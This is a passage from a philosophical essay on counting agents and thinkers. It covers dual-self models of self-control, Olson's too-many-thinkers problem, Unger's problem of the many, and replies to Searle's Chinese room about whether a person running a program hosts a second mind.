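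The short-run self always chooses its favourite action, so the long-run self can predict its response perfectly. To bring about any action it wants, the long-run self will use the form of self-control that reduces utility least. We can therefore leave out the short-run self and describe a single agent who chooses actions to maximize the sum of u(a) − C(a) over all periods, discounting later periods at a constant rate. Fudenberg and Levine prove that every equilibrium of the game in which the short-run self always chooses its favourite action corresponds to a solution of this one-agent problem, and vice versa.

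Suppose that eating a cake would bring an agent 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of harm later, after discounting, while refusing it would bring neither. Eating it is worth 10 − 12 = −2. If the effort of resisting subtracts 1 unit, refusing is worth −1 and she refuses. If she is tired and the effort subtracts 5, refusing is worth −5 and she eats the cake. One can describe this as a long-run self that gave up a fight because it took too much effort, or as a person who found resisting too unpleasant, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

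The proof doesn't show that there is only one agent, because the one-agent and two-agent descriptions predict the same choices. But it removes a reason for believing in two. Fudenberg and Levine say that one can interpret the model as a single self with two interacting subsystems. Their short-run self would also be a very poor agent. It lasts for one period and has no plans, so it can't manipulate anyone, though others can manipulate it.

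The number of short-run selves also depends on how the economist divides up time. Splitting each day into two periods doubles their number. In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the standard model is too sensitive to such choices, since adding periods in which nobody does anything can change its predictions. This sensitivity disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future. That is a sensible repair, but the number of real agents wouldn't depend on how an economist divides up time.

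### Two valuation systems in the brain

Brain scans might reveal two agents where behaviour doesn't. Fudenberg and Levine support their model with a study by Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues, *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), in which people were scanned while choosing between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. Some regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one voucher was available immediately. Other regions, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were active whatever the delays, and were relatively more active when people chose the later voucher. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient one both contribute to such choices.

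But people usually value an immediate reward more highly, so the first set of regions might have been responding to value rather than immediacy. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value during Intertemporal Choice* (2007). They offered people 20 dollars at once or a larger sum after a delay of up to six months, and used each person's choices to estimate how quickly money lost value with delay. Activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex matched these estimates, falling quickly with delay in impatient people and slowly in patient ones. A purely impatient system should have responded much the same way in everyone and largely ignored distant rewards. So the results favour a single system that values rewards at any delay.

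Later studies suggest that other regions influence this valuation or the choice that follows it. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) scanned dieters as they decided which foods to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected how tasty the foods were, and in the dieters with good self-control it also reflected how healthy they were. When these dieters resisted tasty but unhealthy food, a region in the lateral prefrontal cortex became more active and seemed to adjust the valuation. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) briefly disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of the rewards and their choices between two delayed rewards didn't change.

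Figner's result is evidence that resisting an immediate reward requires a brain region that valuing it doesn't. Like Hare's result, it therefore supports a distinction between processes. To find two agents in the scans, one would also have to show that each set of regions had its own beliefs and pursued its own goals. The fact that two regions favour different choices isn't enough to show this.

### When conflict would suggest two agents

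Schelling's reviewer in Partisan Review mentions a man who has sworn off cigarettes and hides the packet in a place his addicted self can't remember. If he just forgets where he put it, he is one forgetful man. But suppose that every evening he goes straight to the hiding place, sees that someone has been searching nearby and moves the packet. Every morning he has no idea where it is, and he leaves a note saying he has lost all interest in smoking, hoping that whoever hides the packet will relax.

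This would be hard to describe as one agent who changes his mind. The evening side has information that the morning side can't use, and each side has a plan that it resumes every day. Each also chooses its tactics based on what the other believes and wants. The morning note would make no sense if its writer expected the reader to remember writing it.

None of these features would be enough alone. Someone can have beliefs they never bring together, like David Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton, and still be one thinker. People who keep their work apart from their family life often have separate plans. People also act strategically against themselves when they put the alarm clock across the room, but this works because it makes staying in bed unpleasant, even though the person who hears the alarm knows who put it there and why. A strategy that succeeds only because the other side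 doesn't know about it is much better evidence of two agents, since it requires both separate beliefs and a plan based on them.

Even then, the man might contain only one agent at a time. If the evening side did nothing during the day, he would resemble Locke's day-man and night-man. There would be evidence for two agents at once only if both sides acted at the same time, for example if one hand wrote the misleading note while the other moved the packet. Patients with dissociative identity disorder may describe such contests, but experiments have found that their identities share more memories than the patients report, which weakens the case for separate beliefs.

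Two agents don't have to be in conflict, either. Two people can agree about everything, and each hemisphere of a split-brain patient might have its own information and make its own decisions while wanting just what the other wants. So separate information, even without conflict, can be better evidence for two agents than conflict alone. This is why the smoker, whose conflicting desires don't come with separate information, gives us so little reason to count two.

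### Korsgaard on acting as one

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that we are unified because we have to act. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Derek Parfit, she imagines that the two halves of your brain disagree about what to do and send conflicting signals to your limbs, so neither half can carry out its plan. Since they share one body, they have to reach a decision together. Korsgaard thinks this practical necessity makes you one person at any given time, whether or not some further fact about your experiences also does.

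She adds that deliberation itself requires unity. Your strongest desire may always win, but you can't think of it that way while you are deciding. You have to regard yourself as something over and above your desires that chooses which to act on. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is your action only if it comes from you as a whole and not from some force at work in you. She takes the idea from Plato, who compares the soul to a city. A city acts when its citizens follow its constitution, and on her reading, a person acts when reason governs on behalf of all the soul's parts.

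This explains why the smoker should care about her conflict. If she keeps undoing in the morning what she decided at night, she can't carry out any long-term plan, so she has to settle on one policy to be an effective agent. But Korsgaard's view makes it hard to say who buys the cigarettes. If an action must come from the whole person, the purchase seems to be either a defective action or not the smoker's action at all. Korsgaard accepts that actions can be defective and agents more or less unified. Davidson's account is simpler, since the man who goes back to the park acts intentionally, for a reason of his own, though against his judgement.

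A need to cooperate also doesn't turn two agents into one. Two people in a three-legged race have to agree on which leg to move, and conjoined twins may have to agree on where to walk, but they are still two people. Korsgaard can answer that racers can untie their legs and pursue separate lives, whereas the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient must share one life. This difference makes it reasonable to treat the patient as one agent for most purposes. It doesn't settle how many subjects she contains, because two subjects could reach a joint decision without sharing any experience. The need to act also can't explain the unity of consciousness in someone who is completely paralysed and has stopped making plans, but who still hears the rain while feeling a pain in her back.

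## The too-many-thinkers problem

Split-brain patients, people with separate memories and people in deep inner conflict raise the question of a second subject because their minds are disunified in some way. Another argument for extra subjects applies even to a healthy person sitting in a chair with a single stream of consciousness. If it works, whenever someone sits in a chair, more than one thinker is there. Eric Olson, who holds that we are animals, uses it against philosophers who think we are something else.

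### Olson's argument

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, starts from three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being in your chair.

It follows that you are the animal. Olson means that you and the animal are one thing, not two things in the same place. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

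Many philosophers want to reject the view that you are an animal because of what they think would happen in a transplant. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the upper part of your brain, into another head. The person who wakes up there remembers your life and has your plans, and most people judge that this person is you. But the surgeons have only moved an organ from one animal to another, and the original animal stays behind without a cerebrum. You and the animal would then be in different places, and nothing can be in a different place from itself. Neo-Lockeans, who think as Locke did that we persist through some kind of psychological continuity, conclude that you were never the animal, even when you and it were made of the same matter.

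Neo-Lockeans seldom deny the first premise. Olson points out that a theory that rules out animals would probably also rule out anything else we might be, such as things that animals constitute. Neo-Lockeans must therefore say either that the animal doesn't think, although it has a healthy human brain, or that you share your chair with another thinker.

### Three complaints

*Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* distinguishes ontological, epistemic and semantic aspects of the objection that the animal would be a second thinker alongside the person. The ontological objection is that there would be too many beings. Sutton illustrates this in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem* with two friends who meet for coffee and would be four thinkers. The animal would also seem to be a person by Locke's definition, since it can reason and think of itself as itself. If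 so, some persons would persist as animals do, and neo-Lockeans would be wrong about what it takes for a person to persist.

The epistemic complaint is that you couldn't know which thinker you are. You may believe that you are the person and not the animal, but the animal believes the same thing on the same evidence, and it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* compares this to a machine that makes a perfect copy of whoever steps into it. Two people wake up in identical boxes, each remembering having stepped in, and neither can tell whether she is the original. Brueckner and Buford's *Thinking Animals and Epistemology* (2009) argues that Olson's premise about what we can know is implausible. But the copying case suggests that the worry is real unless something other than introspection can tell you which thinker you are.

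The semantic complaint is about the word "I", which normally refers to whoever is speaking or thinking. If two beings think "I am hungry" with the same brain at the same moment, that rule doesn't single out either of them. A theory of "I" might solve this problem, and perhaps the epistemic one too, without reducing the number of thinkers.

### Could the animal fail to think?

Sydney Shoemaker rejects the second premise. He holds that what makes a state a belief or a pain is what it tends to cause, including later states in the same subject. *Shoemaker's Problem of Too Many Thinkers* describes his example of a man working on a long mathematical problem while surgeons move his cerebrum into another head. Because of a local anaesthetic he notices nothing, and at the end he can recount every step. Neither human animal had the cerebrum for the whole calculation. Shoemaker infers that neither had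 the mental states involved, because those states had their normal effects in something that moved from one animal to the other. On his view, an animal has a brain but lacks the properties that thinking consists in, and only the person thinks.

One can resist the inference by saying that one animal began the calculation and another finished it, without either knowing it. The man's apparent memories don't rule this out. Suppose surgeons put each half of Adam's brain into a different head while he is calculating. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both remember starting the problem, but they can't both be Adam. At least one of them therefore remembers someone else's thinking.

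A more serious objection is that if a human animal with a healthy brain can't think, no animal can. Shoemaker accepts a version of this for dogs. He thinks that whatever has a dog's feelings would go with its cerebrum if that were transplanted, so it isn't the animal. The animal would then have evolved an organ of thought that never enabled it to think. Human animals would also be zombies, with working brains but no experience. Shoemaker could answer that the animal still benefits from the clever behaviour the organ produces. Even so, it is much easier to believe that dogs are animals that feel things than that there is only one thinker in the chair.

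Lynne Rudder Baker takes a middle position, on which the animal has thoughts that require a concept of oneself, but only derivatively, because it constitutes a person who has them. The animal is also derivatively a person, so it makes no mistake when it thinks "I am a person", which makes the epistemic complaint less worrying. But the animal uses the same brain to feel toothache and to fear dying, and it's hard to see why it should have the toothache in its own right and the fear only derivatively. And since Baker counts having the fear derivatively as really having it, you can still ask whether you are the one who has it in your own right or the one who has it derivatively.

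### Whom "I" refers to

Noonan, in *The Thinking Animal Problem and Person Pronoun Revisionism*, accepts that both the animal and the person think. He argues as follows:

1. Persons, and only persons, are what first-person thoughts are about.
2. All persons persist through psychological continuity.
3. Some healthy adult human animals don't persist in this way, since each of them was once a foetus with no mental life to continue.
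4. Healthy adult human animals have true first-person thoughts.

It follows that some of the animal's "I" thoughts are about the person who shares its matter. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is true because it is about you. You can also know that you aren't the animal, because you are whatever your "I" refers to, and "I" refers only to persons. Like Noonan, Schechter thinks that "I" can refer to something other than the thinker, since she holds that each hemisphere of a split-brain patient uses "I" for the whole patient.

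Olson objects that we would call anything with a psychology just like ours a person, without first asking about its history. It also seems mysterious that a creature with all your intelligence couldn't think about itself in the first person. Noonan replies that the animal doesn't lack any skill. Whether something persists through psychological continuity depends on its whole history, just as being a future prime minister does, and no present thought, however sophisticated, can guarantee a particular history.

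This explains why intelligence isn't enough, but not why the reference of "I" should depend on a thing's history. Noonan says the only answer is the transplant intuition, the judgement that you would go with your cerebrum. Someone who doubts that judgement therefore has no separate reason to accept his account of "I". The account also leaves the number of thinkers unchanged. Noonan observes that if Fido would go with his brain in a transplant, there are two thinkers where Fido is. Since dogs have no first-person thoughts, a theory of "I" can't solve the problem in their case.

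### One thought with two thinkers

Sutton accepts that both thinkers exist and denies that they cause any trouble. Overlapping things share their weight, as Baker's statue and its lump of clay do. A 150-pound body and its 9-pound arm therefore weigh 150 pounds together, not 159. In general, the combined amount is the sum of the two amounts minus whatever they share.

Sutton explains this in terms of supervenience. One thing supervenes on another if it can't change without a change in the other, as the calories in a drink can't change unless the ingredients or their quantities do. Thinking supervenes on physical parts, and the person and the animal share the parts relevant to thinking. Adding the animal's mental life to the person's and subtracting what they share leaves one mental life, so when both have a headache, there is only one headache.

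On this view "I" is ambiguous. Someone who says she never kicked in the womb is talking about the animal, and someone who says she would wake up in a new body after a transplant is talking about the person. Most of the time, as when she says she likes chocolate, she could be talking about both. Cleeveley (2024) also treats "I" as ambiguous, and adds that "I am two things" is not true on any reading.

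Sutton answers the epistemic complaint with a comparison. Suppose you are driving on a stretch of road that highways A and B share. You can't see any difference between them, but you know that you are on A because you know that you are on both. Similarly, if you know that a person and an animal both have your thoughts, you know that a person has them.

But although a driver can be on two roads, nobody can be identical with two things. Knowing that a person has these thoughts tells you that you are a person only if there is no further fact about which of the two thinkers you are. Sutton can deny that there is such a fact, because the question "What am I?" has a true answer on each reading of "I". This may disappoint neo-Lockeans who want to discover what we really are.

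The overcrowding complaint also survives in part, since Sutton shows only that there isn't too much thinking, and there could still be too many thinkers. Sutton replies that we often ignore overlapping things when we count. A travel mug and the tumbler that is part of it both hold your coffee, but you would say that one thing is holding it. Olson thinks that this way of counting does little to make a second thinker easier to believe in. He may be right, but then his objection is only that the view is surprising.

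### A thinker the size of a brain

Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit avoid the second thinker by identifying the person with the thinking part of the animal, roughly the brain. According to Olson's *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings* (2015), Parfit assumes that an organism thinks by having a part that thinks, as a locomotive is powerful because it has a powerful engine. On this view, the animal thinks only derivatively. You would go with your transplanted brain because you were that brain, or some part of it, all along.

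Olson asks why the thinker should be the brain instead of the head or the whole animal. The answer must be that a true thinker contains only the parts directly involved in thinking, which excludes the animal's feet. But some neurons are involved in imagining faces and others in remembering names. By the same principle, the thing that imagines your friend's face isn't the thing that remembers her name, and nothing does both. The principle therefore replaces the brain-sized thinker with many smaller ones, each doing only one kind of mental task.

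The view also conflicts with the idea that we persist through psychological continuity. Your brain could end up in a jar of formaldehyde, and if you are your brain, you would be in the jar. Parfit might say instead that you are a "functioning brain", which shares its matter with the ordinary brain but stops existing when thought stops. Then two things would be thinking your thoughts, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Parfit can't say that one of them has superfluous parts, because both have exactly the same parts.

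But Olson faces a version of the problem himself. If a brain could think in a vat, it is hard to believe that it gained this ability when surgeons cut away the skull around it. It would have to be thinking in your head now, and it isn't the whole animal. The same reasoning applies to your head, and even to all of you except one finger, because that part could go on thinking if you lost the finger. So if you are the animal, you still aren't the only thinker in your chair, and the third premise of Olson's argument is false.

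Olson has been sympathetic to the reply that there are no brains. On this view, particles make up a larger object only when their activity constitutes a life, so there are living organisms but no heads, brains or bodies minus a finger. That would remove the surplus thinkers, but it fits poorly with Olson's argument, because the argument gets much of its force from the ordinary observation that an animal is sitting in your chair, and people are about as sure that the animal has a brain.

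Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, discusses conjoined twins and split-brain patients as further difficulties for the view that we are animals. For example, some conjoined twins seem to be two persons but only one organism, and two persons couldn't both be that organism.

### The problem of the many

Peter Unger pointed to another source of extra thinkers, the fuzzy edges of ordinary things. A cloud might have a million droplets clearly in it and ten more at its edge that are neither clearly in nor clearly out. Including or leaving out each of the ten gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different collections of droplets. If each collection makes up an object, there are 1,024 equally good candidates for being the cloud.

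In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger warns against confusing his problem with the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes one grain at a time and asks when the heap stops being a heap. Unger's problem doesn't require any change, because all the candidates are present at the same moment.

Human bodies have doubtful parts too, such as dying skin cells, loose hairs and atoms about to be exhaled. Ten of them would give 1,024 candidates in your chair, each with a working brain. *Too Many Animals, Too Many Thinkers* argues that those who think we are animals therefore either lose their best argument or are wrong. The argument is in danger because it relies on your being the only thinker in your chair, which you can't be if over a thousand animals are thinking there.

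### Cutter's argument against physicalism

In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter uses this surplus to argue against physicalism, the view that facts about experience consist in physical facts. He argues that if physicalism is true, there are many conscious beings where you are, including parts of you, things that share all your matter, and things that differ from you by a few atoms. He holds that there is only one and concludes that physicalism is false.

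Cutter's argument about the candidates depends on the principle that a huge difference in experience can't consist in a tiny physical difference. Suppose that one candidate is in agony and another, with one atom fewer, feels nothing. For a physicalist, this difference in experience would have to consist in a difference of one atom. A tiny difference can cause a huge one, as when one more straw breaks a camel's back, but the physical difference between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine can't itself be tiny. So if one candidate is in agony, all the candidates are.

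Cutter's argument about parts relies on much the same idea as Gottlieb and Fischer's duplication principle. A copy of your brain in a vat would be conscious, so your brain is conscious too.

Ted Sider replies by comparing being conscious to being a house. A large part of a house isn't itself a house. For example, all of a house except one window isn't a second house, although an exact copy of it standing alone would be a house. Perhaps your brain likewise doesn't count as conscious while it is part of a larger thing with the right internal features. Integrated information theory reaches a similar result with its exclusion rule.

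Cutter calls the reply a "wretched subterfuge", a phrase from Kant. Sider's rule settles which things the word "conscious" applies to, but the brain is still in a state exactly like agony, and Cutter thinks the state itself is what makes agony bad. The objection doesn't apply to houses, because things can't go well or badly for a house.

Cutter thinks that dualists, who hold that experience is something over and above the physical facts, can handle the problem better. The laws that connect bodies with experiences might give the whole cluster of candidates a single immaterial subject, or assign the experiences to one candidate at random. He admits that other possible laws would produce too many subjects. We prefer laws that produce one subject because we already believe there is just one, so the argument is only as strong as that belief.

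Cutter defends the belief partly on ethical grounds. A large person has more doubtful atoms than a small one, and so vastly more candidates. If each candidate counts, we should relieve a large person's headache before a small person's equally bad one, which is absurd. Sutton would count the pains instead of the beings who share them. Cutter replies that if one being is in intense pain, making a second being feel the very same pain would make things worse.

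A second being in pain plausibly makes things worse if it is another person across the room, because that person has a separate pain. This is much less obvious if the second being differs from the first by one atom and shares all its thoughts. A physicalist can therefore accept the extra subjects and deny that a strict count of them measures how much suffering there is.

### Many, but almost one

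In "Many, but Almost One", David Lewis suggests a way of counting that makes "one" the right answer for a cloud even if all the candidates exist. He treats identity and complete separateness as the two ends of a scale. Things that partly overlap lie in between, and things that overlap almost completely are almost identical.

Any two of the 1,024 cloud candidates share at least a million droplets and differ by at most ten, so they are almost identical. When someone looks up and says there is one cloud, we can take her to mean that there is a cloud up there and that every cloud up there is almost identical with it, which is true. If another cloud hangs over the next valley, it shares no droplets with these candidates, and she would be right to count two.

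This method counts all of you, and all of you except a finger, as one thinker. It also makes it less troubling that you can't know which candidate you are, since nothing you care about depends on whether you include a particular skin cell. Whether you are the person or the animal is a more pressing question, because a transplant would separate them.

Almost-identity doesn't work for every surplus thinker. Your brain weighs about three pounds, so it is not almost identical with your whole body. The method also gives the wrong kind of answer about split-brain patients. Schechter's R and L each lack only one hemisphere, so in a patient who weighs 150 pounds they share about 147 pounds and are almost identical. If R and L think separately, as Schechter believes, counting them as one would hide the separate thinkers she wants to count. To avoid this, we should ask, as Sutton does, how far two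 candidates share the parts that do their thinking. A brain and its animal share all of them, while R and L each have a hemisphere that the other lacks.

### Surplus subjects without disunity

The person, the animal, the brain and the 1,024 candidates have matching thoughts, and each could report everything the others could. Experiments like Sperry and Gazzaniga's could not reveal that there are several thinkers, because there is no failure of access to find. Bayne's unity thesis doesn't rule out several thinkers either, since it allows several subjects to have the same unified experiences.

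Gottlieb and Fischer's first procedure limits the number of subjects in a split-brain patient to two only if we add the principle that unified experiences have a single subject. Olson's argument challenges that principle, so anyone who keeps it needs to answer him. Unity therefore can't be the only rule for counting subjects.

One could try to restore unity as the only rule for counting subjects by defining a subject as a bundle of unified experiences, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson do. There would then be one subject in your chair if there is one bundle. But the number of bundles depends on whether the thinkers share one headache, as Sutton believes, or each have their own. Bayne distinguishes experiences partly by whose they are, so on his scheme two subjects can't share a headache. Partly shared experiences raise the same difficulty of telling one experience from two exactly alike.

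The better course is to add a rule about overlap. A candidate doesn't add to the count if it thinks only with parts that others already think with and has no thoughts that they lack. Failures of unity may then give us a reason to count R and L separately, while the overlap rule stops us from counting the whole patient as a third subject. The rule wouldn't remove a second mind from Searle's man, however, because that mind would understand Chinese when he does not, even though it would use his brain.

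## Whether a person running a program hosts a second mind

If the person and the animal in your chair were distinct, they would be two thinkers with a single set of thoughts. Searle imagined a man who runs a program to answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. His example raises the opposite possibility, that one brain could support two thinkers with almost no thoughts in common.

### The memorized program

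Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules, which identify symbols only by their shapes, to choose which ones to hand back when others come in. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, and the ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

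Critics answered that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. *Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, reproduces a passage in which Block defends this reply. He says that if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it doesn't follow that Bill's company hasn't.

Searle responds by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorizes the rules and the stores of symbols, does every calculation in his head and leaves the room. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle infers that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

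But a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's example of modules in our brains that solve the equations we need for catching a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them on paper. So something in the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

### Searle on the two subsystems

Searle considers the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, which have little to do with each other. He objects that they are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the symbols. Searle's critics think something else in the man knows what they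 mean, and describing his knowledge again doesn't refute them.

He also says that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules written in English. Block accepts something close to this, since he describes an English system that implements a Chinese one, meaning that the English system's activity makes the Chinese system run. This kind of dependence doesn't require the two systems to share any thoughts, just as your thinking depends on neurons that don't have your opinions.

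Searle's argument is stronger when he asks what evidence there is for a subsystem that understands Chinese. He says the only evidence is that the man can pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its written conversation from a human being's. The example puts in doubt whether passing the test is enough for understanding, so his opponents can't assume that it is.

Searle adds that if a suitable input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, because digestion can be described as information processing. This argument is less convincing. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), a debate about the memorized program, Stevan Harnad, a psychologist who sides with Searle, points out that one could read a coherent correspondence into the program's symbols but not into a stone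 or a thermostat. Nobody could read one into a stomach either, at least not a correspondence that kept giving sensible answers to new questions. Harnad doesn't think this makes the program a mind, but it gives Searle's opponents a principled reason to exclude stomachs.

### Cole's virtual persons

The philosopher David Cole argues in "Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity" (1991) that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, the one who understands is a "virtual person", distinct from the man and from any computer that might replace him.

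Searle was thinking of programs that answered a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be those of the man running the program, because his memories, beliefs and character, apart from his industriousness, would have no effect on them. If someone else took over his job, the questioner would still seem to be talking to the same person.

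Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, with no information passing between its two halves. The Chinese respondent denies knowing any Korean, the Korean respondent denies knowing any Chinese, and they have different memories and opinions. Rapaport (1990), in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, sets out Cole's argument in steps that amount to the following:

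1. The Chinese respondent is not the Korean respondent.
2. The man is the Chinese respondent if and only if he is the Korean respondent.
3. He can't be both, because then they would be the same person.
4. So he is neither.

The second step relies on symmetry. The man does the same kind of work for both respondents and resembles neither, so nothing could make him one of them rather than the other.

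The argument is valid, but conflicting answers are not enough to support its first step. David Lewis's beliefs about Princeton also conflicted, and he was one person. The reason to count two respondents is that each has a full set of memories, opinions and abilities, and neither set affects the other.

### From a different mind to an actual one

Cole's argument shows that the Chinese respondent, if there is one, isn't the man, but it doesn't show that there is one. Rapaport makes this point when he says that Cole's bilingual program would produce at most two minds, because Cole hasn't argued that anything in the case understands Chinese or Korean. The encyclopedia illustrates virtual persons with two characters in a video game, one clever and fluent in Chinese, the other stupid and limited to English. Neither character can be the games console, which can't be both clever and stupid, but that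 is no reason to think that either character has a mind.

Cole can accept this, because his conclusion is conditional. Even a conditional conclusion undercuts Searle's argument, because Searle's evidence that nobody understands Chinese is that he himself wouldn't. Searle therefore needs an argument that there is nobody else in the man. In the 1992 symposium, the computer scientist Donald Perlis complains that Searle offers only his opinion that his is the only mind there.

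Cole has also tried to weaken the intuition behind that opinion. He imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows that it is squirting chemicals at its neighbours. His neurons would find it incredible that together they produced someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. A host's failure to notice a mind that it produces is therefore poor evidence that the mind does not exist. But we already know that Cole understands English, and we do not already know that the Chinese respondent understands Chinese.

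Harnad replies that Searle never meant to offer a proof. The theory that running the right program is enough for a mind implies that you could acquire a second mind by memorizing rules, and Harnad counts the implausibility of this against the theory. Perlis answers that the theory predicts a second mind, so denying that there is one amounts to denying the theory. Harnad is right that a consequence can count against a theory for everyone else even if its supporters expect it. But the judgment that this consequence is implausible is only as reliable as our intuitions about a feat that nobody could perform.

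Searle's own theory might provide an argument against a second mind. He thinks that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain and that simulating it is not enough, just as a simulated fire burns nothing. This lets him dismiss a version of the program that runs on water pipes, because pipes are the wrong kind of stuff. But the memorized program runs in a living brain. Searle would have to say that this brain's activity produces the man's understanding of English and no other understanding. His reason is that memorizing the program won't teach the man Chinese, which is again a claim about the man. To rule out a second mind, he would need to say which brain processes produce understanding, and he leaves that open.

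Cole needs a reason to think that running a program can create a mind at all. He can't rely on good conversation alone, because Searle disputes that it is enough to show a mind is present. Rapaport refers to arguments he has made elsewhere that such a program realizes the abstract structure of someone who understands Chinese, and that understanding can consist entirely in relations among symbols. Searle denies this, saying that rules for handling symbols by their shapes supply syntax but no meaning. So whether the man hosts a second mind depends on a general theory of minds, and more detail about the man won't settle it.

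### Following rules and running a program

Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist in the symposium, thinks that the man isn't running the program. A computer's circuits make it go through the steps, whereas the man reads the rules, chooses to obey them and can stop. Hayes compares him to a programmer who works through code with pencil and paper to find a mistake. If Hayes is right, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't refute the theory that programs create minds, but the man doesn't host a second mind either.

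Hayes allows that the rules might somehow become part of the man's brain, so that Chinese questions put him into a kind of trance and something else took over his body. Hayes thinks a split personality would then be the most natural description. He suggests asking the man "How's it going?" in English while the man is working out a Chinese answer. If the man says that he is busy with the rules, he is only simulating a computer.

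Block answers that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them, and that an irritable reply in English would show only that the mechanism is defective. Perlis adds that computers also interrupt one task to do another. Harnad asks what would change if the man practised until he could follow the rules as absent-mindedly as an experienced driver steers a car. Hayes thinks the difference matters, because an explanation of how a machine can have a mind shouldn't rely on someone in the machine who already has one. That is a good reason not to use the man to explain minds, but it would be strange if a second mind came into existence when he stopped paying attention, even though he went through the same steps.

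In Block's own version of the case, you follow the program without a trance, as a job from nine to five. During working hours you respond to everything as the program dictates, apart from an occasional glance at your watch. If someone speaks to you in English, you may even answer "No speak English", because the simulated person once learned the phrase. At five you go back to being yourself. Locke's day-man and night-man take turns, but in Block's case you would be awake and bored while the Chinese speaker was thinking, so there would be two thinkers at once.

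Block says that the Chinese speaker may have thoughts even if the person running the program is unaware of them. He compares this to multiple personalities that are unaware of one another. The memory experiments on dissociated identities weaken the comparison, but his logical point doesn't depend on it.

### Whether the man understands without knowing it

Rapaport doesn't accept that the man understands no Chinese. He distinguishes a program, which is a text, from a process, which is a program being run, together with a record of the next instruction and the current values. If anything understands Chinese, he says, it is a process. Because Cole's bilingual program passes no information between its halves, it produces two processes. The man implements both but is identical with neither, so Rapaport thinks Cole's argument wrongly relies on identity instead of implementation.

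But Cole concludes that the man is neither respondent, and Rapaport's distinction supports that. The two disagree mainly about what follows from it. Cole infers that the man doesn't understand Chinese, whereas Rapaport thinks that whatever the process does, the thing carrying it out does too.

Rapaport argues that the man in the Chinese room could understand Chinese without understanding that he does. He compares the man to a student who follows a complicated set of instructions without knowing that they find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 12 and 18, she gets 6, so she has computed the greatest common divisor, although she may not know what one is. Likewise, someone who presses calculator buttons as instructed may be adding without realizing it.

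The examples work because computing a divisor requires only getting the right result in the right way. Searle would say that understanding requires more, and that a person who can't say what any sentence is about doesn't understand the language, whatever he writes. Rapaport himself wonders whether it is really the calculator that adds, in which case the man would understand Chinese only "indirectly and ignorantly".

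Perlis describes a similar example differently. Someone might follow rules about patterns of dots that amount to brilliant chess, without knowing there is a game. Perlis says that chess is being played but that this person isn't playing it. Harnad says no chess is being played, because a game needs a player and there isn't one. The three agree about what the rule-follower does and knows, but disagree about whether an activity must belong to someone who knows about it.

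### Hidden knowledge with a life of its own

Stored grammar and P.S.'s information about the flames gave us no reason to count a second subject. The knowledge behind the Chinese answers would differ in the ways that matter most, because the Chinese respondent would draw conclusions from all sorts of beliefs, have its own preferences, and talk about a past the man never had.

One could still describe the man as one fragmented person, using the kind of access table that Elga and Rayo propose. He says he had toast for breakfast when he answers in English and rice porridge when he answers in Chinese. But Lewis's conflicting beliefs were about the same town, and he revised them when he noticed the conflict. If the man learned Chinese and read his old answers, he would wonder whose breakfast they described, rather than conclude that he had been wrong about his own. The reasons for attributing inaccessible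 knowledge to one person therefore apply much less well here.

Perhaps the answers don't express the knowledge of any mind in the man. A phrase book contains correct Chinese sentences, but the knowledge behind them belongs to the people who compiled it. Searle similarly holds that the symbols in a computer have meaning only in the minds of those who program it and those who interpret its output. This explains a program with a few prepared answers about restaurants well. It is less satisfying for a program that can discuss almost anything, such as ChatGPT, because its programmers can't have known most of its answers in advance. Searle can still say that the answers have meaning only for their readers, but then he is relying on his general theory again.

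### Applying the direct-interaction criterion

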